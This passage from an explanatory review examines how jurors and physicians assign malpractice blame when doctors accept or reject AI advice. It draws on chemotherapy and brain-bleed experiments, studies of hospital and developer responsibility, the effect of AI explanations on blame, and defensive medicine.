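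Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the laypeople, considered both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence that physicians considered standard care is weak, because the dose itself had no statistically significant effect among them (P = 0.23). The physician sample was smaller than planned, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

These results only partly support the legal advice that doctors are safest when they provide standard care and use AI only to confirm it. Standard care helped with lay participants, but it didn't fully protect a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice. Both papers describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, which here means only that any difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. In the 2020 sample, accepting the nonstandard advice scored 0.54 points higher than rejecting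 it.

Participants may also have been reacting to hindsight. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the doctors who rejected the AI's advice had rejected correct advice. The radiologist in the brain-bleed case did the same. Jurors might be just as harsh on a doctor who ignored a colleague's correct warning, but neither the chemotherapy nor the radiology experiments tested this.

### Blame for the hospital and the developer

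All of these experiments measured only judgments of the doctor, so they can't show whether people also blamed the committee that set the alert threshold or the company that built the software. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. The reaction was weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

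The finding gives hospitals a reason to make sure that doctors engage with the software's output, but also to claim that doctors do so when they don't. Such a claim could leave a nurse or radiologist in a moral crumple zone.

*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often assign liability to developers and institutions. The paper is a protocol for an experiment with about 300 Romanian adults, which will test whether people shift responsibility from the surgeon to the developer as AI takes over more of the planning of facial surgery. The team had not collected data when it published the protocol in September 2026.

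### Whether an explanation changes the blame

None of the experiments on doctors' liability varied whether the software explained its output. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) did, in three studies with 1,153 US residents. The first study was about a rejected job applicant, and the other two were about emergency patients.

In the second study, a woman called Taylor goes to hospital with common symptoms of a heart attack, and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. The system gives one of three responses:

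- no explanation
- that she has no pre-existing conditions
- that she is a woman.

After eight hours, the patient either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the hospital deserved.

Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much participants blamed any of them. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the organisation using the system. Taylor's death increased blame mainly for the hospital. The third study added an explanation based on race, which doctors may lawfully consider in kidney disease, and participants reacted in much the same way.

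An explanation therefore affected blame when it revealed a bad reason for the decision. This is evidence against the idea that explainable systems automatically make it easier for the public to hold people responsible. Explanations still matter, since without one nobody would have known that the system had ranked Taylor lower because of her sex, and participants would have had less reason to blame the developer.

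The result may not apply to the radiologist. In these studies the AI system made the decision itself, so participants had no clinician to judge. The explanations were also single sentences that anyone could understand, unlike a heat map or a list of feature attributions. Lima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

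*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* surveyed 68 clinicians. They rated the AI in one of three scenarios as less explainable than the AI in the other two, but their ratings of responsibility didn't differ significantly across the scenarios. However, the scenarios described different clinical situations, and the study was large enough to detect only large effects.

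Legal scholars have considered how an AI system's explanation might affect liability, but they haven't tested it. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares an "Oracle", which gives no explanation, with an "AI Colleague", which does, and analyses how liability might fall on the medical side or the manufacturer in each case. No one seems to have published an experiment that varies the explanation when a physician signs the decision, so it isn't known whether a heat map would lead jurors to blame the radiologist more or less.

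### From a short description to a verdict

Participants in the AI experiments read a short description and answered on their own. Real jurors hear from experts on both sides, who would argue about what the error rates mean. The radiologist's expert might say that half of all flags are false, and the patient's expert might reply that the other half are bleeds. The experiments presented the rates as settled facts, so they may overstate how much an error rate would help in court.

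Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the effect of a flag larger. Suppose 12 jurors are drawn at random from people like those in the brain-bleed experiment. If each has a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so in about 56% of juries, and if each has a 72.9% chance, at least seven will in about 92%. If juries usually reach the verdict the initial majority favored, a 17-point difference between individual jurors becomes a 36-point difference between juries. But discussion might also lead jurors to notice that the radiologist had to dismiss many false flags that night.

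The German physicians are also imperfect substitutes for court experts, because many may have had little experience with malpractice cases or the drug in question. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size.

All the descriptions also begin after the patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance of being found liable after harm from the chance of harm occurring. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice would injure the patient may well be legally safer rejecting it, even though jurors would judge the doctor more harshly if the rejection led to harm.

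### The incentive to order extra tests

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they change a patient's care mainly to reduce their own legal risk. Baird told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and health care becomes more expensive.

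If the radiologists in the earlier example had ordered another test for each of the 116 flags they overruled, they would have done 57 unnecessary tests for each bleed they found. That may be worthwhile when the test is a colleague's quick look at the scan and the next step is t-PA. It's harder to justify a second scan that delays treatment for 57 stroke patients who aren't bleeding.

Radiologists and AI may also disagree often. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted their software for detecting brain bleeds when it conflicted with their first impression.

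Fear of liability could also push doctors the other way. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians who expect to be held responsible no matter how they use an AI system may ignore it altogether. It argues that physicians' beliefs about legal risk matter as well as the actual risk. A radiologist who has read only that correct AI flags weaken a legal defence may therefore order more tests than the evidence justifies.

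The evidence is also one-sided, because both radiology experiments involved a missed abnormality. Neither tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who deferred to a false flag, with the result that a stroke patient did not get t-PA and became disabled. In the chemotherapy experiments, doctors who followed advice that turned out badly generally got the better ratings. If jurors treat radiologists the same way, agreeing with the software will often be legally safer, even when the radiologist has good reason to think it is wrong.

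In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) expect that physicians shielded from liability when they use AI will rely on it more, even when its recommendations are counterintuitive. A hospital could reduce the pressure on its radiologists by deciding in advance which disagreements need a second reader. The hospital would then have to defend that rule if a patient was harmed, and the radiologist would have to show only that they had followed it and read the scan carefully.
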